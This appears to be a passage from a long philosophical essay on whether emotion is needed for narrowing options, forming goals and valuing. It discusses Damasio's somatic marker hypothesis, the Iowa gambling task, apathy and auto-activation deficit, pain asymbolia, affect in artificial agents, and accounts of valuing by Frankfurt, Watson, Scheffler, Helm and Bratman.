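Ronald de Sousa addressed the problem of relevance in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987). An agent seems to need to retrieve information before it can tell whether that information is relevant, but it can't retrieve everything. In a passage that Ransom quotes, de Sousa says that emotions prevent paralysis by "controlling the salience of features of perception and reasoning". A hiker who is afraid of bears notices a rustle in the bushes and thinks about ways back to the car. Her fear determines which questions she asks, but not what she does. Seager extends the idea by proposing that emotions make a creature experience values as if they were features of its surroundings. These apparent values depend on what the surroundings allow the creature to do.

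Ransom objects that emotions depend on context. A knife is useful when someone is making supper and frightening when an attacker is holding it. Darwin noticed that soup in a man's beard is disgusting, though neither soup nor beards usually are. A person must therefore recognise the context before she can have the right emotion, so Ransom concludes that whatever recognises the context does all the narrowing of options. She considers the counterexample of a rabbit that runs from a hawk whatever else is going on, but replies that few things are so consistently bad for humans, and that running away is closer to a reflex than to reasoning.

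Her argument assumes that a person finishes recognising the context before feeling any emotion. But a woman who hears glass break downstairs at night may become frightened after only a rough guess about what happened. Her fear makes her listen for footsteps, and she calms down when she hears her son swearing in the kitchen. Some other process made the first guess, but fear affected which evidence she gathered next. An alarm can also set off something more flexible than a reflex. In Simon's example, a trained soldier hears aircraft approaching and begins a long series of purposeful actions.

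Ransom accepts that emotions can help narrow the options within a known context, as one shortcut among several. They can't do this alone, because resources and background knowledge also limit the options. For example, most people don't consider taking a helicopter to work, but not because they would dislike it.

Emotions that work quickly may also be mistaken. A fear system that uses very little information can react fast, but it will also react to a harmless snake behind glass. According to Majeed, Jones argued that such systems give grounds for pessimism about how much emotions help practical reasoning. Majeed replies that emotional systems could draw on some of what a person knows and still keep important features of a specialised system.

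### Elliot and somatic markers

Damasio's evidence that emotions narrow options came mainly from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he describes a patient he calls Elliot, who had been a good husband and father and had done well in business. Surgeons removed a tumour, along with damaged tissue from his frontal lobes. Afterwards he still had above-average intelligence and a good memory, but he couldn't manage his life. At work he might spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort documents by date, size or relevance to the case. He lost his job, went bankrupt after a series of bad business ventures, and divorced twice. He described all this calmly and told Damasio that subjects that used to stir strong feelings in him no longer did.

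Damasio offered another patient with similar damage a choice of two dates for his next appointment. For almost half an hour the man listed reasons for and against each date, including his other engagements and the likely weather. When Damasio finally suggested the second date, the man simply agreed.

The somatic marker hypothesis attributes these cases to a loss of learned bodily signals. When an action turns out badly, the person's bodily reaction becomes linked to that kind of situation. When she later considers something similar, the vmPFC helps bring back the reaction, or a simulation of it within the brain. The option then seems bad, and she can drop it before analysing it. A favourable reaction instead draws her attention to an option. The signal can influence her even if she doesn't notice it, so the hypothesis doesn't always require felt affect.

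Drawing on work by Stefan Linquist and Jordan Bartol, Ransom explains that the hypothesis gives markers several possible roles. They could alert someone that she needs to make a decision, help her come up with options, guide and limit her deliberation, rank the options, or drive her to act. The man with the two dates easily found considerations but couldn't stop deliberating. Someone who quickly makes a terrible investment has a different problem, which may have a different cause.

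It is also unclear how markers would direct a search. The philosopher Dylan Evans proposes that emotions tell us which possibilities to explore first and when a result is acceptable. Ransom points out that he doesn't explain how emotions tell us where to start. A person could start with the option that arouses the strongest feeling, but she would need to feel it before she thought through the consequences. This would work for options she had tried or considered before, but less well for new ones.

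### The gambling task

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues designed a card game to reproduce these patients' difficulties in the laboratory. They reported the first results in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (1994). Players start with $2,000 of play money and choose cards one at a time from four decks. Every card pays the player something, but some also take money away.

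| Deck | Pay per card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Several, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Several, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

The players didn't know these figures or that the game would end after 100 cards. Healthy people usually tried every deck and then moved towards C and D. Patients with vmPFC damage kept choosing from A and B, which had larger immediate payouts but lost money over time.

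*Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997) also measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly. The study tested ten healthy people and six patients, regularly stopping the game to ask them what they knew about it. After about ten cards, the healthy players began to show stronger skin responses before choosing from a bad deck, but most didn't report a hunch about the decks until around the fiftieth card. By the eightieth, seven of the ten could explain which decks were bad, and the other three chose well anyway.

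None of the patients developed these anticipatory responses. Three could eventually explain which decks were bad but still chose from them. Bechara and colleagues concluded that unconscious bodily signals guide healthy people before they have conscious knowledge, and that without these signals, knowledge may not be enough for people to choose well.

The game is an odd test of whether emotion narrows a large search, because the player chooses from only four decks, one card at a time. A computer could keep a running average for each deck and choose the deck with the highest. The results are better evidence about how people learn and use values than about how they avoid considering 100,000 sequences.

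### Other explanations of the results

Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) challenged the claim that players choose well before they know why. They thought Bechara's open-ended questions might have missed some knowledge, so they asked players to rate each deck and estimate what it would pay. Players who chose well could nearly always report knowledge that favoured the good decks, so unconscious signals aren't needed to explain why healthy people choose well early on. The result doesn't show that bodily responses have no influence. Bechara and colleagues also replied that conscious knowledge hadn't helped some of the patients choose well.

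Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) offered another explanation for those patients' results. The original order of the cards makes decks A and B look good at first. Deck B has no loss until the ninth card. Players learn to prefer these decks and then have to unlearn the preference. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses appeared early, patients with vmPFC damage did as well as healthy people. Patients with damage further to the side of the frontal lobes did badly in both versions.

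So the patients could learn from losses and avoid a bad deck, provided it hadn't first seemed good. This is hard to explain if they had lost the signals that make bad options unattractive. A defender of Damasio could say that disappointment normally helps people abandon an old preference, and that the patients lack this response. That would be a narrower claim about the role of affect, and it wouldn't obviously explain the man who spent half an hour weighing two appointment dates, since he had no old preference to unlearn.

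The most direct challenge to the bodily part of the hypothesis came from Hannah Heims and colleagues (2004). They tested people with pure autonomic failure, a disease of the nerves that control heart rate, blood pressure and sweating. These people get much less of the bodily feedback that normally accompanies emotion, but they did well on the gambling task. Damasio can reply that the brain simulates the missing reaction, which is part of his original theory, or that other signals, such as hormones, still get through. But if simulation can completely replace the body's reaction, the theory needs only a stored evaluation in the brain. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls had already argued that the brain could use such evaluations directly, and that sending them through the body would be slow and unreliable.

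In their 2013 review, *Performance of healthy participants on the Iowa gambling task*, Helen Steingroever and colleagues found that many healthy players prefer decks with rare losses, including the bad deck B. A preference for B is therefore weak evidence that someone's emotions are impaired. Boban Simonovic and colleagues analyzed skin responses during the game in a 2019 meta-analysis, *Sweating the small stuff*, and found small average effects in the direction Damasio predicts. This supports a link between bodily responses and good choices, but the responses could reflect the player's knowledge of the risks without affecting what he does.

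### What the patients keep and lose

Elliot did well when he only had to reason about a decision. Jeffrey Saver and Damasio (1991) gave him tests that involved thinking of ways to handle a social problem, predicting the consequences of an action, planning steps towards a goal and reasoning about moral dilemmas. His results were normal or better. After producing many good options in one session, he remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do. Ransom takes results like these to show that people can solve some practical problems without somatic markers, at least when the problems aren't their own.

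A simpler deficit may explain some of the patients' difficulties. In 2007, Fellows and Farah asked people to choose between pairs of foods, colours and famous people. Patients with vmPFC damage were more likely to contradict themselves, for example by preferring apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples. The task didn't require predicting anything or searching through a long list of consequences. The damage seems to make it harder to compare values consistently, which could lead to both endless deliberation and poor choices. This supports the idea that choice depends on a system for evaluating options in the vmPFC, but that system might not be affective.

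Patients with vmPFC damage still have goals. Elliot went to work, started businesses and remarried, unlike patients who lose the initiative to do much at all. Patients with vmPFC damage also still have some emotions. Koenigs and Tranel (2007) found that they rejected unfair offers in the ultimatum game more often than other people did, and clinicians often describe them as irritable. So Elliot's case can't show what would happen to someone with no affect.

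### Judging rightly without being moved

Neurologists sometimes call the change in these patients "acquired sociopathy", because previously responsible people become careless of others after a brain injury. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), the philosopher Adina Roskies uses their cases against motive internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must be at least somewhat motivated to do it. Roskies argues that the patients still know what moral words mean and make sincere moral judgements, but that these judgements don't motivate them. Her evidence is their behaviour and their lack of normal skin responses to disturbing pictures.

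If Roskies is right, a person can know what is good and not care. The same problem remained for Broome's chooser, whose beliefs might settle what she ought to want without moving her to act. Roskies's patients suggest that, in humans, something else has to work properly for such beliefs to motivate action, and affect is a plausible candidate.

The skin responses are weaker evidence than they look, because Damasio and colleagues found that the responses returned when the patients described the pictures aloud. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine point out another problem, which is that researchers mostly asked the patients about imaginary people. A man may judge correctly that someone in a story should repay a loan without ever judging "I ought to repay my brother today". Internalists expect him to be motivated only when he makes the second kind of judgement. They also allow that he could be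 weakly motivated and fail to act because something else appeals to him more.

The patients also learned their moral concepts before their injuries. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults whose prefrontal damage had happened before they were 16 months old. They behaved badly, as Elliot did, but they also reasoned poorly about moral and social problems. Two cases can't settle much, but they suggest that whatever the damage disrupts may matter more for learning to make moral judgements than for making them later.

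### When emotion misdirects

Emotion can draw attention to the wrong considerations. In de Sousa's example from Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago directs Othello's attention to how his wife behaves with Cassio. Once Othello is jealous, he finds conclusions compelling that he wouldn't have considered before on the same evidence.

Baba Shiv and colleagues (2005) found that people with damage to brain areas involved in emotion made better choices in a betting game. In each of 20 rounds, players could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss that returned $2.50 or nothing. Betting was the better choice because it returned $1.25 on average. The patients bet in about 84% of rounds, compared with about 58% for healthy players, and made more money. Healthy players became more cautious after losing, although the odds never changed.

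### Narrowing without affect

Chess programs narrow their searches without emotion. Once a program finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it can stop looking at other replies to that move. If each player has ten moves at every turn and the program examines the best moves first, it needs to evaluate only 1,099 of the 100,000 positions five moves ahead to find the same best move as a full search. But chess has fixed rules, so the program never has to work out what kind of situation it is in.

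When Ransom wrote her paper, she could cite the frame problem as a main reason nobody had built a generally intelligent machine. Language model agents can now handle more open-ended situations, using patterns they learned in training to choose sensible commands from an enormous number of possible ones. They show that an agent can learn what is relevant without a body or somatic markers. However, they aren't clear examples of narrowing without affect, because their emotion representations can influence what they do.

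People also have shortcuts that don't seem to involve affect. Pollock's *Evaluative Cognition* gives the example of catching a baseball. A fielder predicts where the ball will land without consciously calculating its path. His brain uses a special-purpose method that is fast because it assumes, for instance, that the ball won't hit a tree.

### Moods against records

In *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents*, Scheutz proposes testing whether affect is useful by comparing agents that have affect-like states with agents that don't. He thinks the comparison should account for the time and energy each mechanism uses, since these may outweigh the benefit of a good decision.

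One of his examples is a robot that must decide whether to keep asking people for directions in a noisy room. It doesn't know how likely they are to understand it. It has a mood with a positive part P and a negative part N, both between 0 and 1. Each failure raises N by a fixed fraction of the distance left to 1, each success does the same for P, and both slowly fade. The robot values another attempt at

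(1 + P² − N²) × p × b − c,

where p is its initial estimate of the chance of success, b is the benefit of succeeding and c is the cost of trying. With invented values of p = 0.5, b = 10 and c = 3, and a mood that moves 30% of the way to 1 after each failure, the calculation goes as follows if we ignore fading.

| Failures so far | Negative mood N | Value of asking again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
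| 1 | 0.30 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.66 | −0.16 |

The robot gives up after three failures without calculating how likely people are to understand it. If its mood moved only 10% of the way each time, it would give up after ten failures. The mood also works as a crude memory, making the robot reluctant to ask again soon afterwards. But the mood mixes everything that has happened recently, so failing to open a door would also make the robot less willing to ask for directions. Scheutz describes such a mood as a substitute for accurate records when the robot doesn't have them.

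He and his colleagues also ran simulations in which agents competed for food and reproduced. The agents evolved states that worked like hunger, thirst and fear, but none that worked like anger. The fear-like state changed how strongly an agent moved away from other agents and obstacles. In other simulations, simple forms of planning didn't improve overall performance, especially after the researchers accounted for the resources planning used. So affect-like states can control behaviour using few resources.

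They were less successful in conflicts over food. The agents that survived most often there counted their wins and losses and used the count to decide whether to fight or give way. They did better than every other type, including agents with lasting states that resembled anxiety or aggression. The count and the robot's mood both summarise past successes and failures, but the count records only conflicts. These results suggest that a specific record can work better than a general mood when an agent can keep one. Scheutz notes that most of the studies measured only overall costs, so the advantage might change if researchers counted the cost of each mechanism separately.

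### Where an agent's values would come from

Pollock accepts that an agent can narrow its search by calculation, but he thinks a sophisticated agent would still need something like a feeling to supply its values. He points out that if only 300 yes-or-no facts about the world mattered to an agent, there would be 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of elementary particles in the universe. The agent couldn't plan separately for each state. Instead, it can adopt goals, such as having something to eat, and consider only plans likely to achieve them.

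The agent also can't store a ranking of every combination of things it values. Pollock proposes that it store numbers for simple features and add them up. If ice cream is worth 5 and a sunny afternoon 3, the two together are worth 8 and don't need their own entry. The agent stores a separate number only for exceptions, such as eating ice cream just after a dill pickle. Pollock estimates that 150 valued features would then need about 300 entries, whereas a full ranking would need at least 2³⁰⁰.

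None of this requires feeling, but the agent needs a source for the numbers. Pollock argues that designers can't build them all in. For example, an agent can't value democracy until it has the concept, which requires a lot of knowledge about the world. He also doesn't see how an agent could discover values as objective facts. So it must acquire values as it learns about the world.

Pollock thinks people's values ultimately come from a general feeling of liking or disliking their present situation. A woman who longs to travel may find that the flights bore her and she hates the food. If she notices that she doesn't like being there, she has a reason to stop wanting to go. At first, bodily states such as hunger and pain affect this feeling directly. Conditioning then extends it to things a person has learned about. Pollock finds it hard to see how any sophisticated agent in an unrestricted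 environment could work differently.

For an artificial agent, though, Pollock treats the degree of liking as a number that the agent can easily read. His argument is therefore about functional affect, which could guide the agent without being felt. The number might not even have to belong to the agent, since a reward from outside can shape a program's values while it learns its concepts, as happened with the language model trained in a maze. Pollock could reply that such an agent would have trouble correcting its values after training ended. If it pursued something new, it would have no signal of its own that this had been a mistake. That is a good reason to give an agent such a signal, but its trainers could also correct it from outside.

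## Patients who feel but stop forming goals

Unlike Elliot, people with damage deeper in the brain may hardly start anything on their own, although they can still do most things when asked. In 1981 the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues described a 25-year-old businessman who had brain damage after a wasp sting. *Disconnecting force from money* (Schmidt, Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues, 2008) recounts that he lay awake on his bed for hours, asked no questions and showed no interest in anybody. He could still play high-level bridge when prompted.

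Doctors call a loss of goal-directed action apathy. *Computational fingerprinting* (Pessiglione, 2021) puts its frequency at 35% after a stroke, 40% in Parkinson's disease and 50% in Alzheimer's disease. Abulia usually means a more severe form, in which people rarely move or speak of their own accord and are slow to answer questions. Laplane's patient had auto-activation deficit, a loss of self-started action and thought that outside prompting can temporarily reverse. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* notes that patients followed over long periods show no significant recovery of initiative.

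### What the patients do all day

*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) describes a 19-year-old woman in Corsica who had survived carbon monoxide poisoning. One morning her parents left her on a bench in the village square to rest before going home, and she was still there after sunset. Another time she lay under an umbrella on a beach while the shade moved away, and her parents found her badly sunburnt.

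One of Habib's own patients was a 60-year-old professor who used to start work at three in the morning. After small strokes on both sides of his brain, he would sit silently in front of his neurologist until the neurologist asked him something, then answer briefly and sensibly. When asked what he had been thinking about, he always said that he had been thinking of nothing. He stayed this way for the seven years Habib followed him. He still taught occasionally, as a routine, and went to board meetings but never spoke first. He explained that he did things "just because I ought to, without any liking or enthusiasm".

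### Depression and anhedonia

People with severe depression may also stay in bed all day, but they feel sad and keep returning to gloomy thoughts. The professor had no such thoughts, and in seven years he never seemed bored or anxious. Anhedonia can include a weaker response to rewards as well as a loss of pleasure.

| Condition | Main loss | What the person typically reports |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | Normal mood, often with energy and pleasure | Sadness and recurring negative thoughts |
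| Anhedonia | Pleasure or interest in rewards | Things he used to enjoy leave him flat |
| Auto-activation deficit | Self-started action and thought | An empty mind, without distress |

Auto-activation deficit is harder to separate from anhedonia than from depression. Another of Habib's patients, a retired police officer, never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without any. When someone fed him, he ate dishes he used to dislike with the same apparent satisfaction as his old favourites. He may have lost some of his likes and dislikes along with his initiative. *Anhedonia relates to reduced striatal reward anticipation in depression* describes a recent tendency to divide anhedonia into problems with wanting, choosing, liking and learning. Under this broader definition, anhedonia overlaps with auto-activation deficit.

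*Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes other idle patients, who talk about their plans and often know what they want to do but lack the drive to begin. They behave much like the professor, so a doctor has to ask what is on their minds to tell the difference.

In *On the relationships between apathy, depression and anhedonia*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) analysed questionnaires from 4,578 people to examine how often the three problems occur together. Among 218 apathetic people in three samples of healthy adults, only 33 had neither depression nor anhedonia. Among 37 hospital patients with major depression, about 84% had all three.

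Even so, answers to the questionnaires fell into five groups: depression, anhedonia, and behavioural, social and emotional apathy. People with more behavioural apathy, who started fewer things, tended to be more depressed (a correlation of 0.47), but people with more emotional apathy tended to be slightly less depressed (−0.28). People with more emotional apathy also tended to feel less sympathy and to be less sensitive to the intensity of negative emotions in faces.

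Questionnaire results suggest that emotional apathy and behavioural apathy are different problems, which we might not expect if feeling were the only thing that motivated people. But the questions about emotional apathy largely concern guilt and caring about other people, so someone could score as emotionally apathetic and still badly want a new car.

### Squeezing a handle for money

Schmidt and colleagues tested whether patients with auto-activation deficit respond to rewards without acting on them. In one task, the patients squeezed a handle as hard as the experimenter told them to. In the other, the amount of money they could win depended on how hard they squeezed. The researchers also measured skin conductance, as in Bechara's gambling task, to see whether the patients reacted to the money.

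Pessiglione, one of the researchers, later gave a formula for tests of this kind. Suppose that a payment of R euros is at stake and that squeezing with a fraction F of one's full strength earns that fraction of it. Leaving out fatigue, the value of squeezing with force F is

V(F) = (1 + kᵣR)F − k꜀F/(1 − F).

Here kᵣ is how much the money counts for the person and k꜀ is how much the effort counts against squeezing. The 1 covers other reasons to squeeze, such as pleasing the experimenter. The best force is then

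F = 1 − √(k꜀/(1 + kᵣR)).

With invented values for the two weights, the formula gives these forces:

| Person | Force for €1 | Force for €10 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (kᵣ = 0.1, k꜀ = 0.25) | 52% | 65% |
| Money has no influence (kᵣ = 0, k꜀ = 0.25) | 50% | 50% |
| Effort costs twice as much (kᵣ = 0.1, k꜀ = 0.5) | 33% | 50% |

Someone reluctant to exert effort squeezes less hard but still squeezes harder for more money. If money has no influence, the person squeezes equally hard for any amount.

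Schmidt's 13 patients with auto-activation deficit showed this pattern. A comparison group of 13 unmedicated people with Parkinson's disease did adjust their force to the money. The groups didn't differ in how they followed instructions to squeeze, so weakness or confusion can't easily explain the result. Their skin responses to the money didn't differ either.

The skin responses matter because a person might not try harder for €10 if the money means nothing to him. If the patients' bodies reacted to the money but their effort didn't change, the problem probably lies between evaluating a reward and acting on it. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that the damage disconnects the two.

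However, people also sweat when they are startled or anxious, so the skin responses don't show that the patients found the prospect of money pleasant. Parkinson's disease often causes apathy too, so responding like Parkinson's patients isn't the same as responding normally, and with groups of 13, a modest difference could go undetected. Ordinary observation may be better evidence that the patients still feel things. According to Schmidt and colleagues, patients with this syndrome may react appropriately to good or bad news, then soon return to their usual neutral state.

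The link between reward and effort also doesn't seem to depend on a conscious judgement about the reward. In *How the brain translates money into force*, healthy people squeezed harder for larger sums even when they couldn't report how much was at stake. They might still have felt a vague excitement, but the result fits the idea that an unfelt signal can raise effort for larger rewards, as affect does.

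In depressed people, by contrast, *Why Don't You Try Harder?* found that emotional arousal, whether positive or negative, made them squeeze harder, but larger rewards did not, even though they felt they had made more effort for them. Pessiglione reports that later modelling found one main consistent difference between depressed and healthy people: effort deterred depressed people more. Sensitivity to reward varied widely. He adds that lack of motivation in depression is more closely associated with apathy scores than with anhedonia scores, so loss of pleasure may not be the main reason depressed people stop trying.

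### Where the connection breaks

The damage in auto-activation deficit usually affects the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help start and select actions. Several loops run from the frontal cortex through the basal ganglia and thalamus and back. In Habib's model, a loop that handles emotion normally drives the loops for movement and thought. When the emotion loop stops, the other two no longer start by themselves, but a request from someone else can still activate them.

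Laplane instead thought that the basal ganglia keep the frontal cortex generally active, and that the patients' frontal lobes are underactive. Habib cites a travelling salesman who became inert after two small strokes in the thalamus. His memory and reasoning recovered within a year but his initiative didn't, which suggests a more specific problem than general underactivity. But blood flow to part of his frontal cortex stayed low all year, so the case doesn't rule out Laplane's explanation.

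### A drug that restored initiative

*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man who had had strokes on both sides of the brain in the globus pallidus, part of the basal ganglia. He had been outgoing, but now spent most of the day at home waiting for his flatmates to come back and cook. After losing his job, he didn't get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He had loved music, but didn't assemble his music system after moving because he "couldn't be bothered". He had normal intelligence and wasn't depressed on any of three standard scales.

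In one test, KD watched a light turn from red to amber to green, then moved his eyes to a target. The faster he moved after green, the more he won, but moving before green cost him 10p. Because people need about 200 milliseconds to start an eye movement, he could win large amounts only by gambling on when the light would turn green. Healthy people gambled in 42% of rounds and KD in 8%.

This might just mean that KD disliked risk, but another test had no penalties. Quick movements to one side earned money, and movements to the other side earned nothing. Healthy people were on average 13 milliseconds faster towards the rewarded side, while KD was equally fast in both directions.

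An hour after a single dose of levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, KD was 27 milliseconds faster towards the paying side. He also gambled more and more as the traffic-light test went on. Four weeks after he stopped taking levodopa, his preference for the paying side had disappeared. It returned when he took ropinirole, a drug that acts directly on dopamine receptors. On ropinirole he talked more freely, took more interest in events and found a job. His apathy score fell from 8 out of 12 to 4, which is within the normal range.

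Practice can't easily explain a preference that disappeared and came back with the drugs. But KD is only one patient, and only the healthy volunteers took levodopa in a blinded comparison with a placebo, so KD's expectations may have contributed to his recovery.

The case suggests that forming goals depends on a system that makes rewards influence behaviour. It is weaker evidence about feeling, because eye movements don't measure pleasure, and dopamine affects wanting more than liking. It would help to know whether, before treatment, KD still enjoyed music when someone else put it on. If he did, he could still get pleasure from a reward but was no longer motivated to seek it.

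In apathetic patients with Parkinson's disease, the response to reward may be weaker. *Reward sensitivity deficits modulated by dopamine are associated with apathy* reports that these patients' pupils responded less to rewards. *Reward sensitivity and action in Parkinson's disease patients with and without apathy* reports that they are also less willing to exert themselves, especially for small rewards, and that dopamine treatment makes them more willing. These patients may do less because rewards arouse them less, whereas Schmidt's patients seem to be aroused by rewards without doing more to get them. Apathy therefore probably has several causes, only some of which reduce action without reducing affect.

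### Pain that doesn't matter

In pain asymbolia, people recognise that they are in pain but don't mind it or try to avoid it. In 1928 Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman who could tell sharp objects from blunt ones all over her body, yet hardly reacted when they pricked, pinched or struck her. The condition is rare, and *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 reported cases.

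Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six more patients in 1988. According to *Pain suffering and the self*, none of the six withdrew from painful stimuli or reacted normally to threatening gestures, and five ignored spoken threats. They seemed unworried by this and unable to learn to protect themselves.

The philosopher Nikola Grahek argued in *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* (2001) that these patients keep the sensory part of pain but lose the affective part, its unpleasantness. On this view, pain doesn't feel bad to them, so they don't avoid injury. This supports the claim that humans need affect for at least one goal, avoiding harm to their bodies.

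Colin Klein objected in *What Pain Asymbolia Really Shows* (2015) that this doesn't explain why the patients also ignore threats, such as a raised fist, that cause no pain. Klein thinks they have stopped caring about their bodies, so pain and danger no longer matter to them. If he is right, pain normally bothers people because they already care about staying unharmed. This resembles McGinn's argument that fear of an animal presupposes a desire to be safe. Grahek could answer that people learn to fear a fist because blows have hurt them, and that the fear fades once pain stops being unpleasant. That answer would work better for a patient who had lived with the condition for years than for Berthier's patients, whom he tested soon after their strokes.

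*Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience* offers another explanation. People normally experience an injury as something that affects them and their prospects. In depersonalization, a person feels detached from her own experiences, as if they belonged to someone else. A patient detached from her pain in this way might feel it clearly but have no urge to escape it.

The evidence may be too thin to choose between these accounts. Schilder and Stengel's patient had trouble understanding language and injured herself, so it is hard to know what pain was like for her. Berthier attributed his patients' condition to damage in the insula, a region folded inside the side of the brain. But *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* points out that the damage often extended beyond the insula and that nobody has replicated the finding. The patient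 described in that paper had lost much of the insula on both sides, along with other regions involved in emotion, and still responded emotionally to pain.

### How far the patients resemble Kai

People with auto-activation deficit behave much as pjeby would expect of someone without emotions. Like Kai, they have few goals of their own but do what others ask. Whether their behavior supports pjeby's prediction depends on what causes it.

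Habib describes his patients' emotional expression as flat, and he thinks a failure in the emotional loop leaves action and thought without a source of drive. If the patients have stopped setting goals because they feel too little, their cases support the Kai prediction, at least for humans. But Habib also allows that they may still feel emotions they no longer express.

If Schmidt and colleagues are right, the patients still respond to rewards, but those responses no longer lead them to act. They then resemble Kai, but not because they lack affect, so they don't support the prediction. They show that affective responses aren't sufficient for self-set goals, because a person can have such responses and still lie on a bed all day.

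Someone who thinks affect is enough for forming goals could reply that these patients lack the right kind. Felt desires are affective too, and the professor said he had no appetite and no enthusiasm. He might have felt pleased by good news without ever longing for anything. In that case, felt desire might be enough for forming goals even though pleasure and sadness aren't. The grip-force experiment can't settle this, because we can't tell from a sweaty palm whether someone longs for the money.

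Shenhav could reply differently. He hypothesizes that people follow the feelings attached to states they bring to mind, and these patients say that nothing comes to mind. A person with normal feelings but no thoughts about the future would then have nothing to pursue. This could explain the woman on the bench. It explains the handle experiment less convincingly, because the experimenters had told the patients about the money and the patients' skin responded to it.

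Like Elliot, these patients all have some affect, so their cases can't show whether it is necessary for forming goals. But the professor doesn't fit the Kai prediction well. By his own account, he got up, ate and sometimes taught because he thought he ought to, which sounds more like Kant's man of duty than like Kai. He had those principles, or at least those habits, before his strokes, so his case shows at most that old goals can persist without enthusiasm. He doesn't seem to have formed a new goal in seven years.

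## Whether valuing is more than wanting

Habib's professor went on teaching because he thought he ought to, although it no longer appealed to him. He may still have valued teaching, or he may only have had a motive to do it. To tell which, we need an account of what valuing something involves beyond having a motive to pursue it.

### Wanting without valuing

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) describes an unwilling addict, who hates his addiction and struggles against it but takes the drug anyway. His desire for the drug moves him to act, so in one sense he wants it, but he doesn't seem to value it. Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) gives examples that don't involve addiction. A mother has a sudden urge to drown her crying child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly wants to hit his opponent in the face with his racquet. Both want to do something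 they give no value at all, not even a value that other considerations outweigh.

People can disapprove of their lasting desires too. Watson compares two men who give up sex. One thinks sex would add something to his life but celibacy will add more, so he is giving up something he values. The other believes his sexual desires are the work of the devil. He may want sex just as much, but he doesn't think he is losing anything.

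According to Watson, a person's values are the ends and principles that they would describe, in a cool moment and without deceiving themselves, as making for a good, fulfilling and defensible life. Together with their factual beliefs, these values lead them to judgements about what to do. The values must also have some influence on what they do, because never being inclined to act on a supposed value would be evidence that they didn't hold it. But other things move people as well, so they sometimes do what they don't think is worth doing.

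On Watson's account, valuing doesn't require feeling, and some feelings are separate from a person's values. Someone brought up to think divorce wicked may feel guilty about leaving a marriage even though he no longer sees any reason to stay. But Watson thinks people value some activities only because they have appetites. Many would consider it a loss if they never felt hungry again and got their nourishment from tasteless capsules. A being without appetites would therefore have fewer things to value, though it could still value some.

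In 1987 Watson conceded that he had confused valuing something with judging it good, since a person can judge something good without being moved by it. Svavarsdóttir points out that someone can judge the Icelandic sagas valuable without being emotionally invested in them or motivated to read them. Valuing requires something more, and philosophers disagree about whether that has to include emotion.

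### Emotion or will

Samuel Scheffler argues in *Valuing* (2010) that valuing involves more than wanting. On his account, a woman who values a friendship believes that it is valuable and treats it as a source of reasons when she decides what to do. She is also susceptible to a range of emotions about it and tends to regard them as appropriate. If she learned that she had hurt her friend, she would be upset and would think she was right to be. She doesn't have to feel these emotions all the time, so she can value the friendship while she is asleep.

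Helm also argues, in *Freedom of the Heart*, that caring about a goal requires both wanting it and having a consistent pattern of emotions about it. A woman who cares about her business is afraid when something threatens it, hopeful when it looks likely to succeed, and angry with people who get in its way. The pattern is rational because, if she hopes the business will succeed, she ought, other things being equal, to worry when it is about to fail. An isolated emotion, such as guilt about a divorce one thinks was justified, doesn't fit such a pattern and so doesn't show what a person cares about. In later work, Helm calls emotions "felt evaluations" and argues that they are rationally connected with both desires and value judgements.

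Frankfurt thinks caring is a matter of the will. Helm reads him as saying that a person cares about something if she wants her desire for it to move her and is satisfied with wanting this. By "satisfied" Frankfurt means that she has no tendency to change her attitude, which doesn't require a feeling of contentment. He says that people who care about something make themselves vulnerable to loss, but that loss could be a setback to their aims without being felt.

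Watson objects that a desire about one's desires is just another desire. If an addict doesn't care which of his desires wins, a desire to be free of his craving is only one more desire competing with it. Helm objects that someone may wholeheartedly endorse a desire to help the victims of a distant famine, have no conflicting desires, and still not care about the victims.

Michael Bratman's account in *Valuing and the Will* (2000) handles the famine case better. He proposes, roughly, that to value something is to have a policy of treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. A policy is a general intention, like a driver's intention to wear a seat belt on every journey. The person in Helm's example might never consider famine relief when planning what to spend, but someone with a policy of giving it weight would always do so, even if she didn't feel sad when the news got worse.

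### A campaigner who would feel nothing

Suppose a woman spends twenty years trying to restore a salt marsh. She raises money, argues with officials and turns down a better job in another city. But if developers built on the marsh, she would feel nothing. She could still value the marsh according to Watson's original account, Frankfurt's or Bratman's. According to Scheffler she doesn't value it, and according to Helm she doesn't even care about it.

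The reason she would feel nothing matters. If she cries when her football team loses but wouldn't mind losing the marsh, we have good reason to doubt that she values it. Perhaps she values the company of the other campaigners. But if she has never felt anything about anything, her lack of grief isn't specific to the marsh, and we have to judge by what she does, such as whether she looks out for threats to the marsh, gives up other aims for it and, if it is lost, looks for another marsh to save.

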